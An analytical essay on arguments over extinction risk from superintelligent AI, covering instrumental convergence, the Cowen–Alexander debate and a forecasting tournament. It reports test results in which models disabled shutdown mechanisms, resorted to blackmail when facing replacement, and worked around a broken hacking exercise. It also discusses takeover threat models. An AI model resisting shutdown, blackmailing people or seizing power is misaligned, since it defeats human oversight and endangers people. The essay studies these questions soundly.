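Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks that the range of acceptable values for an AI system may be wide and that training may be accurate enough to land within it. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people's values differ, yet most people don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. She argues that an AI system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse. Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's older argument that human values are fragile. He argued that if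 someone listed everything people care about but forgot boredom, the best possible future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces could be called fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A philosopher listing values might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but training on many examples doesn't usually produce that kind of error.

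This is a serious objection to the idea that training would miss human values by a wide margin. But developers have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, which is harder than seeing whether a face has a nose. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against concluding that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. Grace grants that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. Today's language models can describe human values very well, but a system could do that without having those values.

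### Does an AI want anything?

Other critics doubt that AI systems have goals at all. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, does not doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers used to argue similarly. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument was that an AI system could want to kill us all only if it had wants, and that it wasn't clear that it had any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now says that he was offering little more than "layer-1" arguments, meaning objections that occur to people when they first think about a subject and to which others have long since given answers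 that need answers of their own.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win depends on how you define the word. It defends its king and exploits its opponent's mistakes, and that is what matters to the person losing. They think training produces this kind of behaviour because persistence works. Their example is OpenAI's model o1. Testers gave it a hacking exercise in which it had to obtain a secret text from a server, but they had forgotten to start the server. The model found a way to start the server so that it returned the text.

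This answer counters the idea that a machine without feelings must be harmless, since a heat-seeking missile has no feelings and is still dangerous. It is less useful for prediction, because people have to see the behaviour before they can know what the machine wants, which is the circularity that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to.

Gowers had avoided the subject for some time. Climate change was his main worry, and he feared that reading about extinction would leave him with unwanted moral duties. He decided to think harder about it when he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal. Then another mathematician gave him the book at a conference dinner. He read it within 24 hours, found it better than the reviews had led him to expect, and reorganised his essay around it. He repeats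 many of its arguments but doesn't share its certainty, and calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position.

He still sees a reason to act. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That calculation doesn't require an estimate of the initial risk, but it does require an estimate of how much mathematicians could reduce it, which is no easier to make.

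### Different goals, the same means

The second step of the argument, instrumental convergence, doesn't require knowing what a system's goals are. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot built only to play chess. Nobody has given it the goal of surviving, but it can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to take over other machines. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would play less chess if it no longer had that goal. Omohundro expected such drives in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

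Bostrom gave the idea a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system could therefore care about nothing but paperclips. He then listed means that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Such a means M is convergent if, for most goals G,

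P(G is achieved | the agent has M) > P(G is achieved | the agent lacks M)

The inequality doesn't show how much M helps or how hard it is to get. A student would be more likely to pass an exam if she owned the university, but students revise instead because that is far easier. Under instrumental convergence, then, almost every agent has some reason to seek power, but other considerations may outweigh it. The reason is stronger when a goal has no upper limit, like making as many paperclips as possible, and when power is easy to get, as it might be for a superintelligence. Bostrom himself warned that the thesis doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because the agent may pursue these means in ways that people wouldn't think of.

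Grace accepts the logic for an agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed goal. One person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube have compatible aims, since everything could be a red cube, but they would still compete for the energy to carry them out. But she doubts that AI systems have to be such agents. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of "if this, do that" rules, without looking for new ways to make the house tidier or trying to improve itself. She also expects customers to prefer rule-following systems if single-minded ones cause damage, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways.

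Yudkowsky and Soares think that such systems will lose out because "wanting is an effective strategy for doing". A fixed set of reactions fails as soon as something unforeseen happens during a task. When Grace wrote in 2022, she could imagine that people would mostly want tools that turn an input into an output. The market has since moved closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and companies now compete to sell agents that work alone for many hours. These agents pursue the tasks people set them, which still isn't the same as pursuing one goal across everything they do.

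Tests in 2025 and 2026 looked for such tendencies in current models. In staged situations, some models disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down before they had finished a task, and some resorted to blackmail after learning of plans to replace them. Critics object that the testers wrote scenarios in which the bad act was the obvious next move. The instructions also often conflicted, and in some shutdown tests the models resisted much less when told clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. A model may also be imitating stories about rebellious machines in its training data, or may behave differently because it detects signs of a test. The results show that the behaviour Omohundro described can appear without anyone programming it, but not that these models have a lasting drive to survive. Even if the critics are right about these tests, later systems could have such a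 drive.

### Why it would not leave people alone

A system could seek resources without killing anyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill people, partly because people might interfere. Humanity on its own might be no match for a superintelligence, but people who have built one could build another, which could be a serious rival. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that removing people would be easier than making everything robust against whatever they built next. The other reason is that the system would be indifferent to people. If it wanted far more energy, for instance, its power plants could heat the Earth until people could no longer live on it.

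The bee analogy is meant to show what this reasoning leaves out. Suppose that in 10,000 BC some bees noticed that humans were becoming powerful and might wipe them out. The bees would be right about the danger, but unless they understood pollination, they would miss humans' reason to keep them alive. Humans may likewise be useful to a superintelligence in ways they don't see. People who use the analogy add that a more capable being can destroy a rival more easily, but can also more easily avoid it or cooperate with it. Most species much weaker than humans have survived so far, many because humans ignore them.

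In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people are useful for many things but hardly ever the best way to do any of them. A human who teams up with a chess engine now makes it play worse. Horses were useful too, but their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. Bees don't fare very well either, since beekeepers breed them selectively, calm them with smoke, and replace their honey with cheap syrup.

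In AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them. If they could, both sides would gain from a deal in which the ants moved elsewhere and people spared them, and people could make such deals with an AI system. She admits that ants can do many things people can't, while AI systems will probably come to do everything people do. Trade can still benefit both sides when one is worse at everything, but only if that side's work is worth more than its upkeep, which stopped being true of most horses once machines could do their work.

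The bee analogy shows that people can't list all the uses a superintelligence might have for them, but they can't list all its reasons for getting rid of them either, so this ignorance supports neither side. The analogy is more useful for thinking about timing, because a new superintelligence would depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, as farmers depended on bees, and would have a good reason to keep people alive until it could replace them.

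A superintelligence might also need only a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on almost any cause that a few people cared about, including protecting animals that most of them will never see. A superintelligence with even a slight concern for people might do the same for them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that most ways of having slightly human-like preferences would not lead to even a slightly nice future for people. That may be so, but a future can be bad without everyone dying. If a superintelligence kept a few thousand people alive in a reserve, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, but the prediction in their title would be false.

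### Who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but they think it is hard to predict exactly how it would attack. They expect it to use technology that people didn't know was possible, and compare people's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives reasons to expect a large gap in ability between AI and humans. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player in three days without studying any human games. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. These facts make it unlikely that AI will stop at human level, but they don't show how much power a given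 gain in intelligence would bring outside a game.

Grace thinks superior intelligence may give a system less power than people assume. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while a person of average intelligence in a rich country today can have drinks delivered from other continents. Most of the modern person's power comes from knowledge that many people have built up and shared over thousands of years, so being smarter than any individual human doesn't make a system more powerful than humanity. People could also use AI tools that have no goals of their own, and these might do almost the same mental work as an AI agent.

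An AI system, however, doesn't start in the Stone Age. It has learned from a large part of what people have written, and its developers can run many copies that share what they find. It would lack humanity's other advantages, such as factories, armies and people who trust one another, so the strength of this step in the argument depends on how quickly it could acquire them or persuade people to use them on its behalf. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the easy call as a loss of control by default, which is easier to support than the prediction that nobody would survive.

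### Only one try

New technologies usually fail at first, and engineers learn from the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work with superintelligence because of a gap between two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and engineers can test whatever they like. In the second, a system could do both, so safety measures have to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody has tested them.

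Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't walk over and repair after launch. Being able to send software updates doesn't help much, because the part that fails may be the one that receives them. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes fun of imaginary engineers who boast that their probe will stay within reach because it has an antenna. Yudkowsky and Soares say any scheme to get a second try with a superintelligence has the same problem, because the scheme itself has to work on the first try.

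This step is a prediction about engineering and about what people can learn in time. Commenters on *Irretrievability* disagreed over whether Yudkowsky believes that experiments before the critical moment teach nothing. One said that he doesn't, and the space probe example supports that reading, since engineers learn from ground tests and many probes work. The dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for a stronger one. If AI improves gradually, the last system before the gap may be very similar to the first one after it, but people may learn very little from the last test if a system improves itself quickly or behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

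Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### How certain the end can be

The argument requires all five steps to be true. Someone who is 90% confident in each step, given that the earlier ones are true, should be about 59% confident in the conclusion (0.9^5). To be 95% sure that everyone would die, they would need to be about 99% confident in each step.

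An outcome can be likely even when nobody can predict the route to it. If a superintelligence had ten independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If all ten required the same factory, they wouldn't be independent, and the chance could be much lower. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of argument about the extinction story in the middle of their book. They say the story isn't a prediction, because any particular sequence of events becomes very unlikely after a few choices, but the ending can be likely because many sequences lead to it.

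Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about goals, writing that a superintelligence could do far more things than build a flourishing human civilisation. But the number of possibilities doesn't determine how likely each one is. Very few arrangements of coloured dots look like a face, yet image generators routinely produce faces because training makes some results much more likely than others. It is an open question whether training also makes good goals much more likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares insist that nobody understands what happens inside these systems. If so, it is reasonable to fear that the goals will be wrong, but hard to justify being nearly certain of it.

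Sympathetic readers are also less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. The reviewer in *Book Review* accepts nearly the whole argument but would add "probably" before "dies". Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%, since any of these is reason enough not to build one. He is more persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a reader who can't tell whether their argument survives the first objection should still see that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine".

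## The exchange between Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander: does not knowing make us safe?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can know the outcome either, and that this is a reason to go ahead with AI. He made this case in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, and other writers soon joined in.

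### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Cowen writes that most Americans alive today have known only a world in which their country was dominant and technology changed too slowly to upset their lives. He expects AI to end this slow change and thinks hardly anyone is ready for that. His main comparison is the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also brought the world the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time or at the start of the fossil-fuel era had any real idea of what was coming. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such a technology, if imperfectly, but that nobody is good at predicting the later ones, including Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

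He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He calls extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future we might imagine, and says we shouldn't be very impressed that it is on a par with them.

Cowen also has an explanation for why clever people talk themselves into fear. Destruction is easier than creation, he argues, and easier to describe. Anyone describing a working society thirty years after superintelligence arrives has to explain how people earn a living, who governs them and why the arrangement lasts, and a listener can object at every point. "Everyone dies" needs much less explaining. So he thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, and end up with an "illusion of predictability".

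This is a better argument than his critics allowed. Suppose that someone gives extinction a 10% chance and then hears a convincing argument for it. If the danger is real, they had a 90% chance of hearing such an argument. If it isn't, they still had an 80% chance, because stories of doom are so easy to tell. Their new probability should be

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.11

or 11%, hardly more than before. If convincing arguments for false dangers were rarer, turning up only 30% of the time, the same calculation would give 25%. Cowen's point is thus a good reason not to move far from where one started. But he gives no reason for starting near zero.

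Cowen himself expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody is good at making. He could defend it by saying that past technologies mostly did more good than harm, but then he would be using history to predict the long-term effects of AI, and pessimists could do the same. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg makes the related point that it is itself a bold prediction to say that AI's effects will be as unpredictable as those of fire or printing.

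Weinberg suggested that technology may be easier to foresee than social change. In 1950 the magazine *Popular Mechanics* predicted that people in 2000 would have video calls, but it still left all the cleaning to "the housewife of 2000". A reader thought this gave the magazine too much credit, because it also predicted that she would hose down a waterproof living room and wash melting plastic dishes down the drain. Weinberg conceded that people may be as bad at predicting technology as social change.

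### The alien starship

Alexander summarises Cowen's essay as arguing that nobody has any idea how AI will go, and therefore it will be fine. He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. He says people made the same mistake for years about when powerful AI would arrive. Because nobody could name a date, they concluded that it was far away, and then AI advanced faster than most of them expected.

To show that a vague threat is still a threat, Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ship definitely won't kill us and isn't worth worrying about.

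The starship is frightening because whoever built it has technology far beyond ours, not because we know so little about it. Biologists who find an unknown beetle in a rainforest may have no idea how it behaves, but nobody fears for humanity, because no beetle has the power to destroy it. The starship example therefore shows that ignorance doesn't cancel a worry we have for another reason. With a superintelligence, that reason is its ability, which is great by definition. The comparison is less apt in one respect, because the starship arrives finished, whereas people build AI systems and can test the weaker ones first.

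Alexander's summary is also unfair to Cowen, who expects great upheavals and never says that everything will be fine. Cowen's advice to "take the plunge" depends partly on a separate argument, that nobody can keep the world as it is, which Alexander doesn't answer. But Cowen also argues that we shouldn't be very impressed by the danger because we can't foresee the future, and Alexander's starship example is a good objection to that inference.

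Alexander applied the same reasoning to AI's ability three years later, in a dispute with the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) admits that progress in AI will level off at some point, but says nobody has a compelling argument for any particular point, including just below human level. This alone gives no reason to expect a level far above ours either, so the evidence for that has to come from the trend. In 2022 language models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that bigger models would manage them and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 was able to do them.

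### Counting the outcomes

Alexander says he has trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tries several. One is that there are, say, a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is 1%. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy some uranium or settle on Venus. Anyone could list enough outcomes like these to get the chance that they kill us below half a percent.

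This calculation uses what philosophers call the principle of indifference. It tells people who have no reason to think one outcome likelier than another to give them all the same probability. With *n* outcomes on the list, each gets 1/*n*. The trouble is that the answer depends on how somebody wrote the list:

| Outcomes on the list | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| everyone dies; not everyone dies | 50% |
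| everyone dies; people survive but lose control; people keep control and prosper; AI stays below human level | 25% |
| everyone dies; 99 different ways for people to survive | 1% |
| 99 different ways for everyone to die; people survive | 99% |

Nothing about AI changes from one row to the next, so the equal shares depend only on how we list the outcomes. Equal shares work for a fair die because its six faces are physically alike and we have seen dice land on each of them about equally often. We have no similar reason to think "the aliens want to study us" is as likely as "the aliens kill everyone". Alexander asks whether it counts as a single outcome if the aliens' religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, and we can't use any rule of probability to answer that.

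On a more charitable reading, Cowen meant only that any detailed story about the future is unlikely, which is true. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out about their own extinction story, many unlikely stories can share a likely ending. Suppose the next century could go in a thousand equally likely ways, each with a probability of 0.1%. If everyone dies in 330 of them, the chance of extinction is 33%. Cowen would then be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, and Alexander would be right in his estimate of 33%.

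The same objection applies to a rule that Alexander himself proposes. If you know nothing at all about a statement, he writes, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. This is the principle of indifference again, with a list of only two outcomes, true and false. Now take three statements of which at most one can be true: the aliens have come mainly to trade, mainly to preach, or mainly to kill us. If we know nothing about any of them, Alexander's rule gives each 50%. The probability that one of the three is true would then be

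0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5

and no probability can be greater than 1.

Alexander could answer that anyone who knows that the three statements exclude one another already knows something about them. The rule would then hold, but only for statements about bloxors. Everybody who understands the word "extinction" knows that it excludes many other outcomes, so the rule doesn't give extinction 50%, and Alexander doesn't claim that it does. He uses the rule to challenge anyone who gives a different number to offer a specific reason for it, rather than appeal to uncertainty alone. The challenge doesn't depend on the rule, because no way of reasoning from pure ignorance leads to a small number or a large one.

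### Inventions that killed nobody, species that disappeared

Cowen may have had a reason for starting near zero after all. Things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so without strong arguments to the contrary, we should expect AI not to do so either. Alexander also considers this version of the argument. He imagines a defender who points out that none of the about one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture killed everyone, and who concludes that the rate is about 0%.

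Alexander then says that a species in the human line has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*. Each time, he says, the new species wiped out the old one, a rate of about 100%. His friends call this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis" and say the only way to win is not to play.

Both records are weaker evidence than they look. Humanity had to survive all hundred inventions for anyone to be here to count them. Even if we ignore that, a hundred inventions without a catastrophe don't prove that the risk was zero. If each had carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, we would still have had a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving all hundred.

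The species evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, and none of them designed its successor or could test it beforehand. Where one species gradually turned into the next, its members had descendants, so it is misleading to say that anyone wiped them out.

It is hard to be unsure which of the two comparisons is right and still be confident that the danger is tiny. Suppose you are 90% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, where the extinction rate is 0%, and give the remaining 10% to the successor species, where it is 100%. Your probability of extinction is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 10%. To get below 1%, you would have to be more than 99% sure that AI is like the printing press and not like a new species. It is just as hard to be unsure and confident of doom, since that would take near certainty that AI is like a new species. The 10% is not a serious estimate, because the calculation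 assumes both rates are right and ignores every other comparison.

Whether AI is more like an invention or a species depends on what it does. A printing press prints only what someone wants printed. AI agents that work alone for hours are less like a press than any AI product on sale in March 2023, though people still decide what most of them work on.

### What number does "distant" stand for?

The last version Alexander considers is that if nobody can prove something will happen, we must treat its probability as zero. He compares this to early in the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence that it didn't either. When we can't prove something either way, he argues, we have to make a best guess. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, we can guess that it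 doesn't, because most things don't.

Alexander asks Cowen to put a number on his "distant possibility", which might mean 33%, 1%, or the 5 to 10% that the median AI researcher gave in a survey by Katja Grace. He suspects that Cowen likes the phrase because it sounds like both an admission that the risk isn't zero and advice not to worry about it. If Cowen gave a number, he would have to show that it justified both.

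The demand for a probability is fair to someone who calls the danger distant, because that is already a vague estimate. It is less fair to someone who is agnostic. Such a person might say that anything from 0.1% to 50% seems defensible, and that picking a point in between would give a false impression of knowledge. They would need a way to make decisions without a single probability, but they wouldn't be committing a fallacy.

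Alexander's own number has problems too. He says he arrived at 33% after thinking about the question a lot, but his reply to Cowen gives no calculation that would lead someone else to the same figure. He has also published a lower one. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, puts Alexander's estimates between one in five and one in three, and remarks that even the lower figure makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The odds of extinction are twice as high under the higher estimate as under the lower one, and nobody has a record of past cases to judge which is better. Even at 33%, Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive, and he is open about this.

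### Predicting without a scenario

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Cowen's essay almost line by line. He doubts that radical changes are as unforeseeable as Cowen thinks. He suggests that when people first mastered fire, somebody could have predicted that they would harness more and more of nature, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. That prediction would have been right, though it leaves out almost everything. But Mowshowitz picked it after seeing how things turned out, as Yudkowsky and Soares did with their "easy calls".

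Mowshowitz makes the same kind of prediction about AI. He expects systems that are more intelligent and faster than people, easy to copy and goal-directed to take control of the future by default, without this depending on any particular scenario. He thinks the Earth suits people because they have been shaping it with no rival intelligence working against them. This argument doesn't require the long-range foresight that Cowen doubts we have, because it is about what a more capable agent can do to a less capable one. But like Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, it depends on the systems' goals, and agnosticism about those goals would weaken it.

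He adds that if we were truly agnostic, we should notice that most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value. This argument makes the same counting mistake, but in favour of doom.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had debated Cowen in person, tried to answer Cowen's historical argument with an example from history. He regards AI at human level or above as the most powerful weapon anyone will ever have built, and compares controlling it to controlling nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, stray geese nearly triggered the early-warning systems and with them a launch of American missiles. Someone listing the ways a nuclear war could begin would probably not have thought of geese. People still had good reason to want reliable control over the missiles, even if they didn't believe in any particular scenario.

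Aschenbrenner also thinks Cowen's record should count against him. A year earlier, Cowen had said that forecasts of human-level AI made his head hurt, and had more or less dismissed the idea that anyone could make such forecasts. Aschenbrenner writes that the people who had correctly predicted rapid progress were largely those building the systems, and that many of them were worried. He admits that he had underrated AI himself until a few years before.

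This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee anything about AI, but weaker evidence that the same people are right about extinction. Researchers could extrapolate from measurements of how language models improve as they grow. They have no such measurements for disasters, and a person who is good at one kind of forecast may be poor at the other.

### No option of standing still

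Cowen expects readers to object that they wouldn't board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway. He therefore sees a choice between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. The benefits he lists include cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer American lead. If America waits, he expects China to build the technology, and he sees no chance of an international agreement when countries can't even make the United Nations work.

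Unlike his agnosticism, this argument is about what people should do, and it can hold even if the danger is large. Mowshowitz illustrates this with numbers he doesn't endorse. The probability that everyone dies might be 50% if America builds the technology quickly, and 75% if America leaves it to China. Building it quickly might then be the better choice, but that wouldn't mean the danger was small. As for the plane, he says that if everybody has to fly one day, he would get to work on airplane safety.

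The argument also requires comparing two futures that, according to Cowen, nobody can foresee. If we are radically uncertain about a world with advanced AI, we should be about as uncertain about a world that delays it for ten years. Cowen does have reasons for preferring the first, such as the benefits of past technologies and the threat from China, but his critics can dispute these as they would any other evidence.

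Aschenbrenner accepts much of this part of Cowen's case. He agrees that the plunge is coming, that America must stay ahead of China and that the good will probably outweigh the bad. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next twenty years at only about 5%. But he says he is optimistic because he thinks people can solve the control problem if they make a serious effort. His optimism is therefore not a reason to do less, because his forecast already assumes that people will do the work. Cowen's optimism may rest on the same assumption. Through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, he has paid for some research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

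Aschenbrenner recalls that during the pandemic one camp wanted endless lockdowns and another wanted to let the virus spread, but neither pushed for the vaccines that did the most good. He proposed both a crash programme of alignment research and independent testers to examine powerful models before their release. Both proposals suit someone who believes neither that progress will stop nor that all will be well.

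Aschenbrenner reports that Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had neither applied historical analysis nor dealt with the argument about China. Cowen is right that Alexander didn't deal with the argument about China, but Mowshowitz had answered it at some length, and called a race with China the nightmare people had been warning about for decades.

### Where Cowen has moved since

Cowen has since changed his reasons more than his conclusion. In Conversations with Tyler (2025), his podcast, a listener asked how people could discuss the danger more productively. He said that those who worry should send their arguments through peer review, as climate scientists had done, and offered to referee papers for free. In his view peer review has confirmed that the climate is warming, but has given much weaker support to the claim that the costs are rising. He added that market prices don't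 support the worriers, that most superforecasters don't either, and that the "burden of proof is on them". (A superforecaster is somebody with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.)

This is a stronger position than that of 2023, because it appeals to evidence and could be disproved. Cowen exaggerates when he says the worriers still refuse to go through peer review, since Bostrom published his paper on instrumental convergence in an academic journal in 2012. But the worriers have nothing like the climate literature, with its thousands of measurements. The burden of proof can settle who has to produce the next argument, but not how likely the danger is.

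The argument from markets is harder to assess. Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to turn their fears into investments. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) answers that they have, and that they mostly advised him to buy. He recalls tips such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well. People who fear AI and people who are thrilled by it both expect it to become enormously powerful, and share prices mostly reflect that shared belief. Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, but prices might still contain some information about extinction, because if many people expected to die soon, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. That information would be hard to separate from everything else that moves prices.

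Cowen is no longer agnostic about AI's effect on the economy. In May 2026 he predicted that AI would raise American growth from 2% a year to 2.5%, not to the 20% or 40% that some people in Silicon Valley expect, because government, universities, healthcare and charities will be slow to adjust. At that rate, Fortune (2026) reports, he expects the national debt to settle at a manageable level. After thirty years the economy would be about 16% larger than without the extra half point. He may well be right, but he argued in his essay that nobody could say what AI would do over those decades, and his forecast assumes that humanity will survive them. He still makes the argument about rivals. In March 2026 he wrote a column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, against slowing down while America's enemies do not.

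Not knowing can also be a reason to find out more. Gowers joined the panel of Tsimerman's AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he should be, and because the stakes were high enough that he wanted as many people as possible to think about the problem. Cowen's appeal to superforecasters is the easiest of his later claims to look into, since many superforecasters have estimated the probability of extinction and argued about it with people who fear it will happen.

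## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: can a probability of extinction be justified?

Cowen is right that most superforecasters give extinction from AI a low probability. The main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers, asked them how likely humanity was to die out, and offered them money for changing each other's minds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) call the tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, but they think governments should ignore its forecasts.

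### Four months of argument

The organisers asked 172 questions. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's writing. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

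The organisers could score forecasts about the next few years by waiting to see who was right. That is impractical for 2100 and impossible for extinction, since nobody would be left to do the scoring. For years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends for such questions. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer their predictions were to the others' answers, the better they scored. The hope is that people will predict careful forecasters best by thinking hard about the question themselves, because careful thought should lead everyone towards the truth. When researchers tried the method on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

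The method fails if people can predict each other without knowing anything about the question. Members of a close family can often guess how the others will vote, but that doesn't help them guess who will win the election.

### What the two groups said

Narayanan and Kapoor give the spread of estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median is the middle estimate. A quarter of the estimates are below the lower quartile, and a quarter are above the upper quartile.

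| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | too close to zero to read off the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median estimate of 3% is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the experts disagreed even more with one another, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one. Quoting 3% as the view of AI experts hides this wide range, and only 29 people answered the question as AI experts.

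The superforecasters did see some danger in AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that they gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI about 2%. They thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074%. One reason participants gave for rating extinction so much less likely than catastrophe is that millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down.

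Neither group represents a whole profession. According to the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, parts of which treat extinction from AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that experts who spend a summer debating extinction with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas.

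Another, more worrying comment points to a separate survey in which the organisers asked members of the public for the probability of extinction, either as a percentage or as odds such as one in a thousand. Those who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because the experts had thought about the subject before and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect far smaller than a millionfold could still be much larger than the roughly eightfold difference between 3% and 0.38%.

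The reciprocal scores seem to favour the less worried side. The median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters and 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, a group of only five people. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored better because they already knew how the others think.

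### Why hardly anyone changed their mind

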